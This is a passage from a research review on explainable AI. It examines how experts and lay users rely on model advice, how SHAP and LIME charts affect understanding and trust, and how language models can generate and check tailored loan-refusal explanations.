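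Neither form of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both slowed tutors down, from about 6 seconds per remark with the verdict alone to 10 to 12 seconds with an explanation. Written reasons also significantly increased the share of GPT-4's mistakes that people repeated.

Accuracy can stay level while people catch fewer mistakes because it has two parts:

accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × R

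GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases. When the tutors saw only its verdict, they were right on 34% of the cases it got wrong and, by calculation, about 79% of the cases it got right. Adding written reasons changed these figures to 25% and about 85%. The tutors followed more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and their overall accuracy rose slightly because most of the advice was correct. Had GPT-4 been right only 60% of the time and the tutors behaved the same way, the reasons would have lowered their accuracy from 61.2% to 60.7%. An experiment can therefore find that the same explanation helps or harms, depending on the accuracy of the model the researchers chose.

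The lay people did better with advice because they followed it more, while the tutors more often overruled GPT-4 when it was right. The tutors' expertise did not justify this, since without advice they did no better than the lay group. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and both groups had read the same guidelines. Someone classifying people by role would still count the tutors as experts. The result supports Suresh and colleagues' warning that a person's role does not show what they know. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people with decades of practice.

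GPT-4 alone had an accuracy of 80%, higher than any group in the table. If accuracy were all that mattered, a school would do best to rely on the model alone.

### Knowing when to hand over a case

In the experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could either predict each case themselves or delegate it to a model without first seeing its prediction. Few other studies offer this choice. Before starting, half of the experts received an explanation of the model as a whole, with three worked examples and SHAP plots of how predictions changed with each input, such as living space or year of construction.

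In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of apartments. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. In the second, people who worked in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 real loans. In the table, overconfidence is the share of cases that participants expected to get right minus the share they got right.

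| | Agents, no explanation | Agents, explanation | Finance workers, no explanation | Finance workers, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 43.3 | 29.3 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Share of cases delegated | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Result for all cases together | Average error of €335,426 | Average error of €183,929 | 63.2% correct | 66% correct |

The explanation did not noticeably improve the agents' own estimates. The researchers tested this by having agents decide whether to keep or hand over one apartment before seeing any of its details. Agents who kept it priced it no better with the explanation than without. The improvement came mainly from better choices about which apartments to keep. The plots showed many agents that the model weighed factors differently than they did. They became less sure of themselves and handed over more of the apartments they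 would have priced badly.

In one of the paper's examples, the plots show a loan officer that the model gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new customer, which she had considered unimportant. She starts to doubt her judgement of new customers and leaves those applications to the model. This benefits the bank if her judgement of them really was poor, but leads to worse decisions if the model had merely picked up a spurious correlation.

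In the loan experiment, the adjustment was coarse. The researchers had tested all the loans on other people beforehand. On hard loans, which people judged correctly 46.2% of the time, the explanation lowered participants' confidence from 67.5% to 61.0%. On easy loans, which people judged correctly 80.5% of the time, it lowered confidence from 69.8% to 66.2%, although participants were already underconfident about these loans. The gap in confidence between easy and hard loans therefore grew from about 2 to about 5 percentage points, while the gap in accuracy was about 34 points.

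Confidence fell mainly among participants who said that the model's approach differed from their own. The researchers did not assign this difference at random, so other characteristics of those participants may explain the fall. They recruited 200 finance workers and analysed data from 152, after excluding those who had not paid attention. Haag's checklist lists exclusions on that scale as a possible source of bias.

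In these experiments, professionals made better decisions about single cases after seeing a global explanation, because their task was to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Under schemes such as Calderon and Reichart's, people who deal with single cases would get local explanations instead. No group saw local explanations of the cases, so the experiments do not show that global ones are better for this purpose.

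The agents still priced too many apartments themselves. If the model had priced every apartment, the average error would have been €113,524. Assigning each apartment to whichever of the two would price it more accurately would have reduced the error to €92,450. The agents therefore had some information that the model lacked, but they could not reliably tell in which cases it made them more accurate.

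### First the prediction, then the explanation

In most experiments, participants see the prediction and the explanation together. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed them separately. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a few lines of reasoning from a language model.

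| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's prediction made the students more accurate, and the explanation made them more confident. In cases where a student had disagreed with the model and the model was wrong, the students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation, so on balance the explanation did not help them recognize the model's mistakes. The sample was small, and the task was unfamiliar to the students. A loan officer might get more from an explanation that refers to things she knows.

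In a follow-up, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 other students different kinds of advice from models that were right on six of ten puzzles. Students' accuracy was 24.6% without advice and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding anything to the model's bare prediction made no significant difference. Students who saw the probability of each answer did best, though possibly by chance. The researchers then calculated that accuracy would have reached 69.5% if the model's answer had been used whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and the student had decided the rest. They devised this rule after the experiment, so it needs a test on new people and puzzles.

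### Inputs in the expert's own terms

Domain experts can compare an explanation with what they know only if they understand the inputs it refers to. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that a model is only as interpretable as its inputs, even if its arithmetic is simple. They worked with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The social workers had a risk score from 1 to 20, based on a linear model with more than 400 inputs. People had chosen these inputs by hand and named them in ordinary words, but the inputs still caused most of the social workers' confusion and distrust. One was labelled "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed unrelated to the risk.

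What counts as the expert's own terms varied between Zytek and colleagues' projects:

| Experts | What they found useful |
|---|---|
| Online teachers | Broad ideas such as "participation", which combine many small measurements |
| Heart surgery clinicians | The original signals, because summaries of them were harder to interpret |
| Security analysts | The raw network logs, from which they could see which web domains a computer had contacted |
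| Satellite engineers | A mark on values that a program had filled in because the real ones were missing |

Developers often change inputs to suit the model, for example by rescaling incomes or splitting one category into several yes-or-no columns. Zytek and colleagues recommend that developers reverse these changes before showing an explanation. A loan officer would then see that an applicant's debts come to 48% of his income, instead of "debt ratio: 1.7", which is the number of standard deviations above the average. If a program had guessed a missing income, the screen would mark it as a guess, and she could phone the applicant for the real figure.

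The mechanism is plausible, and the complaints from five fields are consistent with it. But Zytek and colleagues drew these lessons from their projects and did not compare the decisions experts made with the original inputs to those made with translated ones. A bank could run that comparison with little extra work, since the model and the explanation method would stay the same. Translation also risks misleading experts, because an input with a familiar name can suggest a familiar reason for a prediction when the model is using that input as a proxy for something else.

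### Evidence the expert can check

An explanation helps someone catch a mistake if it contains something she can check against an independent source. The officer can look up a missed payment in the applicant's file, but she has no such source for checking the claim that missed payments contributed −10 points. The Norwegian clinicians wanted their graph because it led them back to a part of the video that they could judge for themselves.

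The strongest support comes from Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model was again right on six of ten questions.

| Advice | Correct overall | Followed the model when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
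| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students given the language model's explanations followed more good advice and corrected more bad advice, as appropriate reliance requires. They also scored above the model's own 60%. A reader can check a written argument line by line against the question, but has to turn a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes before checking it. The contrast with the puzzles is among the better evidence that the right explanation depends on the task.

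This evidence isn't conclusive. The explanations for the puzzles and the logic questions also came from different language models, and the newer model may have written better ones. The human experts' explanations were just as checkable but helped much less. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting mistakes, so at least one is probably a copying error. Even with the best explanations, the students left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

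Similar past cases also give people evidence they can check, but the results in Haag's summaries are mixed. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, examples helped people notice a model's mistakes about the fat content of meals. Chiaburu and colleagues found that examples made people better at identifying wild bees, but also more inclined to follow the model blindly. People who can check an explanation may not bother, especially if the example looks convincing at a glance. Neither study tests Arya and colleagues' suggestion that a loan officer should see similar past applicants, who are much harder to compare at a glance than bees.

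### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designers ask the expert for her own decision before they show her the model's. If she sees a score of 48 first, she may read the whole file as a weak application, but if she has already decided to approve, the score gives her a reason to look again. The Norwegian clinic required this order in its trial.

Researchers often have people answer before they see a model's advice, but seldom test whether this helps. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, which lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But if everyone in an experiment answers first, researchers can't tell whether answering first helped. In Cohen and colleagues' study, students also answered alone before they saw each prediction, and their final accuracy was well below the roughly 76% that the researchers had told them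 to expect from the model.

The students' answers also suggest how asking people to answer first could backfire. When a student and the model disagreed, students with the lowest confidence in their first answer switched to the model's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest confidence. That is sensible if confident people are usually right. But the estate agents who had seen no explanation expected to price 54% of apartments correctly and managed 11%, so asking them to commit to a price first might only have made them harder to correct.

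## What serves end-users, and whether language models can tailor explanations to them

The bank has already made its decision, so the rejected applicant needs to understand the refusal, notice if it was unfair and work out what to do next. The law may require the bank to give him an explanation he can understand, but it does not determine which explanation he can use. Experimenters often ask end-users how well they think they understood a model and how much they trust it, but less often test whether they understood it.

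### Charts that raised understanding and lowered trust

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) did both in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* They first collected 26 charts from 20 tools that explain single predictions, and classified them by 27 yes-or-no design features, such as whether colour shows the direction of an input's effect, whether the chart prints the size of that effect as a number, and whether it shows the output for altered inputs. Some charts state each input's effect, while others leave the reader to infer it. For example, a ceteris-paribus plot shows how one applicant's result would change as a single input varies, and the reader has to judge from the curve how much that input matters.

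They then tested six of the charts on 438 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw one kind of chart for seven loan scenarios. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it was heavily biased, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data. In one scenario, a man and a woman differed only in sex, and the model approved only one of them.

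The comprehension questions asked whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed towards each answer. Other questions covered trust and fairness. The table gives average scores, which can be compared only within a column.

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall (a staircase of bars) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
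| SHAP force (one divided bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus plots | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People most trusted the two charts they understood worst. Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. Perceived bias accounts for nearly all of it. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, then, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.63 fewer points of trust (0.27 × −2.35 = −0.63). After controlling for perceived bias, the researchers found no significant link between comprehension and trust.

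To test whether these links are causal, they changed one thing at a time in three experiments with another 380 people. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit effects to the ceteris-paribus plots | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Keep the biased model, but use a busier chart instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

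The last row is the most worrying for anyone who measures success by trust. The model was just as unfair as before, and people understood it about equally well, but they noticed less bias and trusted it more. A bank that chose the chart that produced the most trust would have picked the ceteris-paribus plots, with which people noticed the least discrimination. Trust is informative only if the experimenter also varies the model's quality and checks that trust changes with it, as in the second row. Even there, everyone saw a chart designed for high comprehension, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with a poor chart would have missed the improvement.

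Self-interest affected trust even more. People who expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them, trusted it 1.26 standard deviations more. A refused applicant's trust may therefore depend more on the refusal than on the explanation.

Two features of the study limit how far its results generalise. The comprehension questions favour charts that list each input's contribution, and ceteris-paribus plots were not designed to rank inputs. Sex is also an obvious source of bias to suspect, and some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. An unfair penalty for short credit histories would probably be harder to spot.

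Kaufman and colleagues also asked people how well they thought they had understood. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with the comprehension scores, so researchers who collect only ratings learn little about who understood the model.

### Lay and expert readers, and readers who cannot see the chart

Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, textual or hybrid*, compared lay people with experts. Lay people preferred visual explanations but did worse with them. A hybrid of chart and text improved their understanding compared with the chart alone, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the less effective of the two.

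Ratings from novices can mislead in the same way. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) watched ten novices and ten machine-learning experts use DashAI, a program for training models without programming. Participants had to produce and interpret partial dependence plots, SHAP values and a ranking of inputs by how much accuracy fell when the program shuffled each one. Between 80% and 100% completed each task. Novices rated the explanations more favourably than experts, who wanted more detail, though the difference in ratings could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

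The paper concludes that explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but nobody used the program without explanations, so the ratings have no baseline. Completing the tasks also doesn't show that novices would catch a faulty model. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were confident too, but missed most of the planted problems.

User studies of AI explanations rarely include people with disabilities. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanations with users. Of these, 33 involved general users, 29 involved domain experts and 17 involved both technical and non-technical people. Only three mentioned accessibility, mainly palettes for colour-blind readers. One of the three included participants who reported a visual impairment, but it gave few details about them. The review found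 no other study that included people with disabilities.

SHAP appeared in 33 of the studies and LIME in 30, usually as charts. Kaufman and colleagues' participants most often named colour as the feature that helped them understand the model. Colour is no help to a blind applicant, and a screen reader that recites a long list of SHAP values may not help much more. In early sessions with people who have sight loss, Peixoto and colleagues found that simplified explanations were easier to follow than detailed ones. They recommend offering explanations in more than one form, which makes written text useful even to applicants who would never choose it over a chart.

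### From SHAP values to a letter

A language model can write such text for each applicant. Take the applicant whose debts and missed payments pulled his score from the average of 70 down to 48, although his income had raised it slightly. The bank could produce his letter in six steps:

1. An ordinary program runs the loan model and calculates the SHAP values. The language model plays no part yet.
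2. The program puts the score, the attributions and a plain description of each input into a fixed record, and something or someone selects the facts that the letter will use.
3. The bank sets a reader profile, such as "applicant with no technical training", which governs the vocabulary, the order of the facts and the amount of detail.
4. The language model writes the letter from the record and the profile.
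5. A second model or a set of rules compares the letter with the record, and sends it back if a number or a direction is wrong.
6. If the applicant asks a follow-up question, the system runs a new calculation and returns to the fourth step.

Musicco and colleagues built the first five steps for predictions of diabetes and stroke. Their fixed record, called an explanation card, is identical for the clinician, the patient and the data scientist. One language model, the Framer, plans the text for its reader, and a second, the Narrator, writes it. A third, the Reviewer, checks that the text suits the reader, keeps to the card, and preserves the direction and relative size of each attribution. It also checks that the text makes no claims about causes or diagnosis and gives no treatment advice. The Reviewer can send the text back for revision up to twice.

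In one stroke case, the Narrator listed all the top inputs under a heading that presented them as reasons for a positive prediction. Two of them, hypertension and gender, had negative SHAP values, meaning they had pushed the prediction the other way. The Reviewer caught the mistake and sent the text back. If the loan letter had the same mistake, the applicant would read that his income had counted against him.

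Errors can enter at every step, including the check.

| Step | A possible error in the applicant's letter |
|---|---|
| Calculate | The SHAP values are correct but do not contain the answer to his question, such as what to change. |
| Select | The letter leaves out the missed payments because he cannot undo them, so he never learns that one was a clerical error. |
| Set the profile | The bank treats him as a novice, although he is an accountant. |
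| Write | The letter gives 70, the average, as his score. |
| Check | The reviewing model overlooks a reversed direction. |
| Follow up | He asks about paying off one credit card, and the system calculates his score with no debts at all. |

The writing error in the table has occurred in practice. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) describe *ContextualSHAP*, a software package that sends SHAP values and charts to a language model and returns an explanation. In early trials, the language model sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the person in question, so they added a standing instruction that defines both.

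Their published example also contains statements that SHAP could not have supplied. One is that a patient's level of a liver enzyme is much higher than normal and may mean liver damage. The level comes from the patient's record, but the medical interpretation comes from what the language model learned elsewhere. The interpretation may well be right, but a reader can't tell which sentences describe the prediction model and which are general medical knowledge, and the enzyme level might affect the prediction for some other reason.

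### A patient's version that lost information

Selecting facts for a lay reader can make a text less faithful. Musicco and colleagues deliberately removed the measured values from the patients' version and moved inputs that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.62 places. They also used a language model to extract the direction of each input's effect from the texts and compared it with the SHAP values. The directions agreed 100% of the time in the clinicians' and data scientists' versions, but 70% in the patients' version. When a single prompt told a language model to write for a patient, the directions agreed 99% of the time.

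A second count, which used fixed rules, gave low figures for all the patient texts because it missed directions expressed in everyday language. Some of the missing 30% may also be directions that were stated vaguely rather than reversed. Either way, many patients would not learn from the text whether an input had raised or lowered their predicted risk, even though the Reviewer was meant to prevent this.

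Musicco and colleagues then used three other language models to rank texts from 14 systems and versions of systems. For patients, these models ranked the full system first, ahead of the single prompts whose directions were more accurate. The ranking was based on how well each text suited its audience, and a text can suit a patient but still misreport the model it explains. A bank that used such a ranking to choose its letter-writing system could end up with friendlier letters that explain refusals less accurately.

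### Follow-up questions as queries

Nearly all the professionals whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted to question a model in dialogue. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that several of the same researchers built for this. Holistic Explainable AI proposes an agent that would serve a similar purpose.

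TalkToModel uses a language model to translate each question into a small query language. If the applicant asks what he would score without his credit-card debt, the translation might consist of three operations: find his record, set the debt to zero and run the loan model. An ordinary program carries these out and inserts the results into the reply, so the numbers come from the loan model and the language model can't invent them. If he then asks "And if I also earned more?", the system can reuse the earlier operations.

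The translator can get the question wrong. In tests by Slack and colleagues, the best version gave exactly the right translation for 63.5% of 200 questions about credit data, 76.8% of 190 about diabetes and 66.4% of 146 about reoffending. On the credit questions, it was right 74.6% of the time when the structure of the query was familiar from training and 44.6% when it was new. The researchers also forced every translation to be valid in the query language, which stops the program from crashing. As a result, a wrong translation still runs, and the user gets a correct answer to a different question.

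The replies restate the conditions, for example that the result applies to people over 30 with a body mass index 10 points higher, so a careful reader could notice a mismatch. The translators were small models from 2022, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

TalkToModel also chooses the explanation method for the user, by running several and keeping the one most faithful to the model. But even the most faithful attribution may not be the kind of answer the applicant needs.

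### Text that makes people feel they understand

The largest recent test of generated text measured only people's own impressions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanations of seven models, including one for credit risk. The explanations included SHAP and LIME charts, partial dependence plots and heatmaps. Each person saw every chart once alone and once with a text that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the image and some background on the model. On five-point scales, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read texts by the older GPT-4o, showed similar gains.

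Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and the gains barely changed when the researchers included only the 75 people who had passed every attention check. But participants didn't have to predict an output or find an error, and the researchers point out that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding.

The prompt also asked the language model to present each chart as supporting human decisions and to mention improvements in accuracy where the original study had reported them. The text for a heatmap of a circuit board stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. People who saw only the heatmap did not get this information. That scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the two largest in trust. Some of the extra trust may therefore be a response to the reported accuracy gain rather than to the explanation.

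Truss and colleagues found that almost all of the gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, people who scored higher on understanding trusted the model less. These results are compatible because Kaufman's participants were judging a model that discriminated, while Truss's were reporting a feeling about models whose quality the researchers did not vary. Together, the studies suggest that if the bank added a fluent letter to a biased refusal, trust would increase without justification.

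Smaller studies of generated text have the same limitation. Dwiyanti and colleagues asked five lay people and two doctors to rate how understandable three explanations of a liver-disease prediction were. The lay people's average rose from 1.55 out of 5 for the SHAP chart alone to 2.64 with a generic text and 3.28 with a text that used descriptions of the inputs. The doctors' ratings rose less, from 3.25 to 3.9 and 4.2, and the doctors wanted shorter text. Seven people are too few to establish a difference between the groups, and the lay people rated even the best version only slightly above neutral.

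Musicco and colleagues had 15 people rate their texts, five for each audience. Clinicians gave an average of 4.7 out of 5 for understandability and 4.1 for trust. Lay people standing in for patients gave the patient's version 4.2 and 3.0. That version often failed to convey the direction of an effect, so the lay readers' lower trust may have been appropriate.

### What people could do after a conversation

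Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested understanding by showing 120 people three image classifiers that gave the same answers for five pictures but had different explanations. Some participants saw LIME explanations and others saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. They had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. Half then spent about 15 minutes asking questions about the explanation method, while the other half read on their own for 15 minutes. Both groups then repeated the task.

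| | LIME, conversation | LIME, reading | Grad-CAM, conversation | Grad-CAM, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best classifier | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |
| Rated own understanding, out of 7 | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.07 → 4.40 |
| Trust in the explanations, out of 7 | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

Conversation improved performance as well as ratings, so this is the best evidence here that answering questions helps lay people understand an explanation. But the ratings were a poor guide to performance. After a conversation, people with LIME rated their understanding almost as highly as people with Grad-CAM did, although they picked the right classifier 53% of the time (chance was 33%), compared with 92% for the Grad-CAM group.

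The answers came from human experts pretending to be an AI system, so the result is more a goal for language models than a test of them. The readers also had no source that could answer their particular questions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of dialogue from the benefit of better information. And the researchers chose pictures for which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations, but an applicant can't assume the same pattern holds for the bank's model.

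The participants' 397 questions suggest what an explainer for lay people has to cover. Many were about basic ideas, such as what a deep-learning model is or how the explanation method works. A letter that restates SHAP values in simpler words would leave most of these questions unanswered.

Slack and colleagues tested their automatic system, TalkToModel, with 45 healthcare workers and 13 graduate students in machine learning. Participants answered some questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and others with a conventional dashboard, and were more effective with TalkToModel. Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard, compared with 54% of the students. The questions had definite answers, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. The system helped people look up facts about a model, but they did not have to judge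 whether the model was right or decide how to treat the patient.

Only one of these studies comes close to the applicant's main question, what he should change. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built a chatbot that explains predictions of heart disease. It uses DiCE to search for counterfactual changes, considers only things a patient can alter, and has a language model judge whether the advice is practical. Thirty-four people played the part of a patient and completed three tasks with it:

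- 82% identified the main reason for a predicted risk.
- 94% found ways to reduce it.
- 88% worked out the effect of a particular change.

The study compared 20 people who had used chatbots before with 14 who had little or no experience with them. No group received plain counterfactual explanations, so the chatbot's own contribution is unknown. The experienced users scored about 19% higher on the tasks (p = 0.006). They asked more follow-up questions, and 65% of them checked the advice against the accompanying charts, compared with 29% of the novices. Novices more often thanked the chatbot and accepted its suggestions. Both groups reported almost the same level of trust.

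None of the role or expertise schemes lists experience with chatbots, so they would group people with and without it together as patients or lay users. In Suresh and colleagues' grid, this experience would probably count as instrumental knowledge of the milieu. If a bank offers a chatbot, the customers with the least chatbot experience will probably be the least likely to check its answers.

The chatbot's designers recommend prompting the language model to give causal reasons for each suggestion, although DiCE has no information about what causes the disease. Tešić and Hahn found that lay people already tend to misread counterfactual explanations as causal, and a chatbot that adds a plausible mechanism may encourage this mistake more than a plain counterfactual explanation would. Participants in the study stated what they would change, but nobody measured whether they followed the advice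 or became healthier.

### The reader profile remains untested

These studies give some support to adding text and answering questions, but not to writing different texts for different readers. Truss and colleagues gave everybody the same text, generated from a prompt that named non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers as a single audience. People with less experience of explanation tools benefited more from it, possibly only because they had more room to improve. The *ContextualSHAP* package has one setting for general readers and another for experts, but the case study used the general one. In the study by Musicco and colleagues, raters saw only the version for their own group.

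In Musicco and colleagues' study, all three language-model judges assigned every text to its intended audience. This shows that the versions differ, which tailoring requires, but not that a patient understands the patient's version better than the clinician's.

To test this, the bank could write an applicant's version and an officer's version of the same refusals, and give each version to half of the applicants and half of the officers. A third group should get a fixed template with the numbers filled in, because a template costs almost nothing and won't misstate whether an input raised or lowered the score unless a programmer made a mistake. Everyone would then answer questions with known answers: which input lowered the score most, whether a stated change would reverse the refusal, and whether the file contains an error worth reporting. Some of the refusals should come from a deliberately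 biased model. If applicants did better with their own version and officers with theirs, the profile would be worth using. If both did best with the same version, the bank could send that version to everyone and spend its effort on answering their questions.
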